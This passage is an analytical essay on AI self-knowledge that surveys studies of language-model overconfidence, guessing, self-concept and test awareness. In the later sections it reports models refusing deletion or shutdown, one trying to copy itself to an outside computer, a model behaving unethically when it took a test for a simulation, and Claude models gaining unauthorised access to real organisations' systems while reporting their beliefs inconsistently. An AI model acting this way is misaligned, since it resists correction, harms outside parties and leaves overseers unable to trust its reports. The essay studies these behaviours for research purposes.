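Exploration can't safely correct beliefs about the agent's own destruction either, because an agent that tries a fatal action doesn't survive to record the result. The theorem on general agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. In Bensinger's anvil example, which is an extreme case, the agent can't return to any earlier state once its computer is crushed.

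The evidence may still exist outside the agent. When most copies of AIXI die in a dangerous world, the few survivors are almost sure that they are safe. An engineer who counted the destroyed copies would see the danger and could warn the survivors. But a survivor could use the warning only if it had a hypothesis in which the destroyed copies were machines like itself.

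## What tests of language models show

Researchers can compare what a language model reports about itself with what it then does. The results bear on only parts of the question, because nobody has shown that these models choose their actions to maximise reward, even though developers train them partly by reward. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that language models have no reward function and produce whatever output best fits their picture of the situation. Tests can still show how accurate a model's self-model is, whether its choices fit that self-model, and whether evidence changes the self-model.

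### Predicting success

Barkan and colleagues compared models' estimates of their chances of success with their actual results on 1,140 short programming tasks. The models were overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't, so the estimates partly reflected their abilities. More capable models were not generally better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, although more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

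In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row. Each accepted contract paid $1 for a working program and took away $1 for a faulty one, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every one would earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70% when it is really 50%, its expected gain from accepting is 40 cents by its own estimate, but it will earn nothing on average.

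After each contract it accepted, the model received feedback on whether its program had worked. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its estimates of its own success fell only a little. Even at the ninth contract, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

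Sonnet 3.5 improved mainly because it became more reluctant to take risks. An agent that only maximised its expected earnings would accept any contract it thought it had more than a 50% chance of completing. Barkan and colleagues allow for risk aversion when they judge the models' decisions roughly rational. Sonnet 3.5's reluctance offset its overconfidence, so correcting only its estimates might make it turn down profitable contracts. The agent without willpower in Compte and Postlewaite's work has the same problem when it judges its chances accurately.

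An evidentialist can't fault the models' estimates on these contracts alone. The formula used for the slip log gives an estimate of 50% after four successes in eight attempts, but an agent with a long record of earlier successes could reasonably stay well above that. It is unclear whether training gives a language model a comparable record.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another estimated the chance of success. The table gives the average estimates at different stages.

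| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate for the finished program | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The drop in confidence during the work was almost no help in predicting which attempts would fail, though it looks like learning. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that the final estimates are so high because a finished program looks plausible even when it is wrong.

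Telling the judging copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad programs by about the same amount. A fixed statistical correction did better, cutting the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to 1. Designers can therefore correct a model's average confidence without making it better at telling its successes from its failures.

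Newer models also overestimate how often they succeed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model did so on command-line tasks, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. On the harder of two task sets, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Blind Spots* gave their estimates before they had done anything. Another possible explanation is that training usually rewards models for completing tasks, not for accurately predicting whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In two text-based environments, a small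 model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and its task performance did not decline. Its original overconfidence was therefore apparently not improving its performance, unlike the confidence of Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer.

### Guessing at facts

Models also answer factual questions when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

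Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, although the same arithmetic suggests that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly.

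A high rate doesn't prove that a model overestimates its knowledge. Suppose a model knows that its best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. A reward-maximiser would therefore answer every question on such a test, even if it knew exactly what it didn't know. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should decline to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the researchers behind the test argue that the usual evaluations encourage guessing. A model trained under such incentives may keep guessing when the scoring changes.

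Even a model whose confidence is perfectly accurate can have a rate above zero. Suppose it has 90% confidence in its answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions and almost none in its answers to the rest. If it answers only those 600, it gets 60 wrong and leaves 400 blank. Its rate is then 60 out of the 460 questions it got wrong or left blank, or 13%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which shows that a language model whose probabilities match its training text must sometimes make up facts of the kind that appear only once in that text. Such a model may invent a fact because it reproduces the patterns of its training text well, even if it has no mistaken belief about how much it knows.

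There is also evidence that models know more about their own knowledge than their guesses suggest. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models tested, if large enough, showed some understanding of how much they knew.

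The programming contracts are better evidence of a false self-model than the guessing rates. The models had to pay for failure, and they still overestimated their chances of success when asked about them separately from their decisions.

### What a model takes itself to be

A reward-maximiser adds up its own future reward, so it needs some view of which future systems count as itself. Suppose engineers are about to replace a program with an identical copy that will earn 100 points. The program loses those points only if the copy is a different agent. Probably no observation could settle whether it is.

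Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models, each on a different answer to what "I" refers to: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The training examples contained only descriptions, with no wishes, plans or value judgements.

The researchers then proposed changes that would each end one of these things, and said that the changes would not affect the quality of the work. Models that identified with their weights refused to have them deleted 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Models that identified with the running process refused to have it terminated 52 points more often. The increases were 27 points for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In most cases, the models became more willing to accept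 changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training hadn't made them more protective in general.

Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if an unrelated model would. Before the training, they approved it 47% of the time for an identical copy and 58% for an unrelated model.

These results make it harder to separate a model's beliefs from its goals. The slipping robot's reward stays the same whatever it believes about its feet. But Hao and Ho changed what the models protected by changing only how the models described themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports a similar result from the 2026 paper *The Artificial Self*, in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and a shutdown that would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal. The assistant's identity was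 described in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Changing that description affected its choices about as much as changing the goal.

A prompt about identity may also imply how the model should behave, so the second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a belief. The prompts in *Epistemic Traps* had the same problem. Hao and Ho avoided most of it by removing goals and values from their training examples, but their models may still have learned to play a role rather than hold a belief.

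Rivera and Africa (2026), in *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, trained some models to claim that they were artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and others to deny it. They then tested the models in scenarios that gave them an incentive to resist retraining or escape oversight. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 on a score for concerning behaviour when trained to claim that it was AGI, and 3.90 when trained to deny it. In one scenario, only the version that claimed to be AGI tried to copy itself to an outside computer. The claim made little difference with two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

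Each version produced only 20 transcripts, from a single training run. Readers of the study also objected that a model trained to make a false boast may learn to be arrogant or dishonest, which could cause the bad behaviour even if the model never believed the boast. Rivera and Africa reply that arrogance may be part of claiming to be AGI. They accept that their training is a poor substitute for a model coming to hold the belief more naturally.

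A model can adopt a self-contradictory description of itself. When such a description is already in their system prompt, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 tend to prefer it to coherent alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 usually notices the contradictions but sometimes finds reasons to accept them. The preference mostly disappears when the contradictory description isn't already the model's own, so it seems to come from sticking to the prompt rather than from the description's merits.

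### Simulated or real

Models also act on beliefs about their situation. According to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a test was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It tended to behave unethically when it took the test for a puzzle or simulation, and to behave well when it suspected a trap.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated a more harmful case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models were working on security exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error left the models connected to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

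Claude Mythos 5 ignored the most evidence. It began in a simulated environment but reached the internet after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions. After that, it mostly described what it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic later showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

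The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies hadn't read the instructions that described a simulation. An agent with good reason to trust its instructions can reasonably doubt a single sign that they are wrong. Suppose it starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each independent observation is twice as likely if the systems are real as if they are simulated. It should still be 98% sure after one observation, but only 44% sure after seven and less than 1% sure after 14.

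For an evidentialist, Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was rational at first but stopped being rational once enough evidence against it had accumulated, probably within the first hundred actions. At action 81 the model noted that what it saw resembled the real internet, yet at action 82 it concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation. It never tested this belief systematically. It used the belief to explain away the evidence against it, which Christensen's Independence rule forbids.

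If rationality requires only self-knowledge, an agent can rationally hold a false belief about the outside world, but not about its own beliefs (a higher-order error). Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about what it believed. When asked at action 81 how likely its target was to be real, it said 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was going ahead. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that they would stay private, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal states gave weak evidence that it was less confident than some of its statements implied. If so, the model may have made a higher-order error, or it may have misreported a belief it knew it had.

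Whether the belief was useful depends on the model's goals. If its only goal was to complete the exercise, the belief helped as long as it kept the model working on an approach that could succeed. But the session ended while the model was still working, so the belief may have brought no benefit. If its goals also included not harming others, the belief became harmful once it led the model to act against real systems, even if the evidence at that moment still suggested a simulation.

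On the view that an agent only needs to predict its rewards, Mythos 5's false belief that it was in a simulation matters only where a real system and a simulated one would respond differently. Mythos 5 noted five times that its next step would work in either case, so the belief didn't harm its predictions for those steps. It also speculated about conveniences that only a simulation would offer. The belief would become irrational once the model kept expecting these after they had failed to appear, but Anthropic doesn't report the model's predictions in enough detail to identify that point.

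Mythos 5's belief that its target was simulated may not have driven its actions. Anthropic edited the record at the point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, then reran the model from there. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan as intended, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

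Whether going ahead at a 5% chance of real harm was rational depends on the stakes. Suppose completing the task earns 1 point and harming a real organisation loses 100. Going ahead is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4 points, so the model should have stopped even if its 5% estimate was right. An agent that counts only the point for completing the task would go ahead however likely the harm was, and would have no reason to find out whether the systems were real.

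Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. The bias appeared in some of the model's training by reward but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that reward did not directly favour it.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
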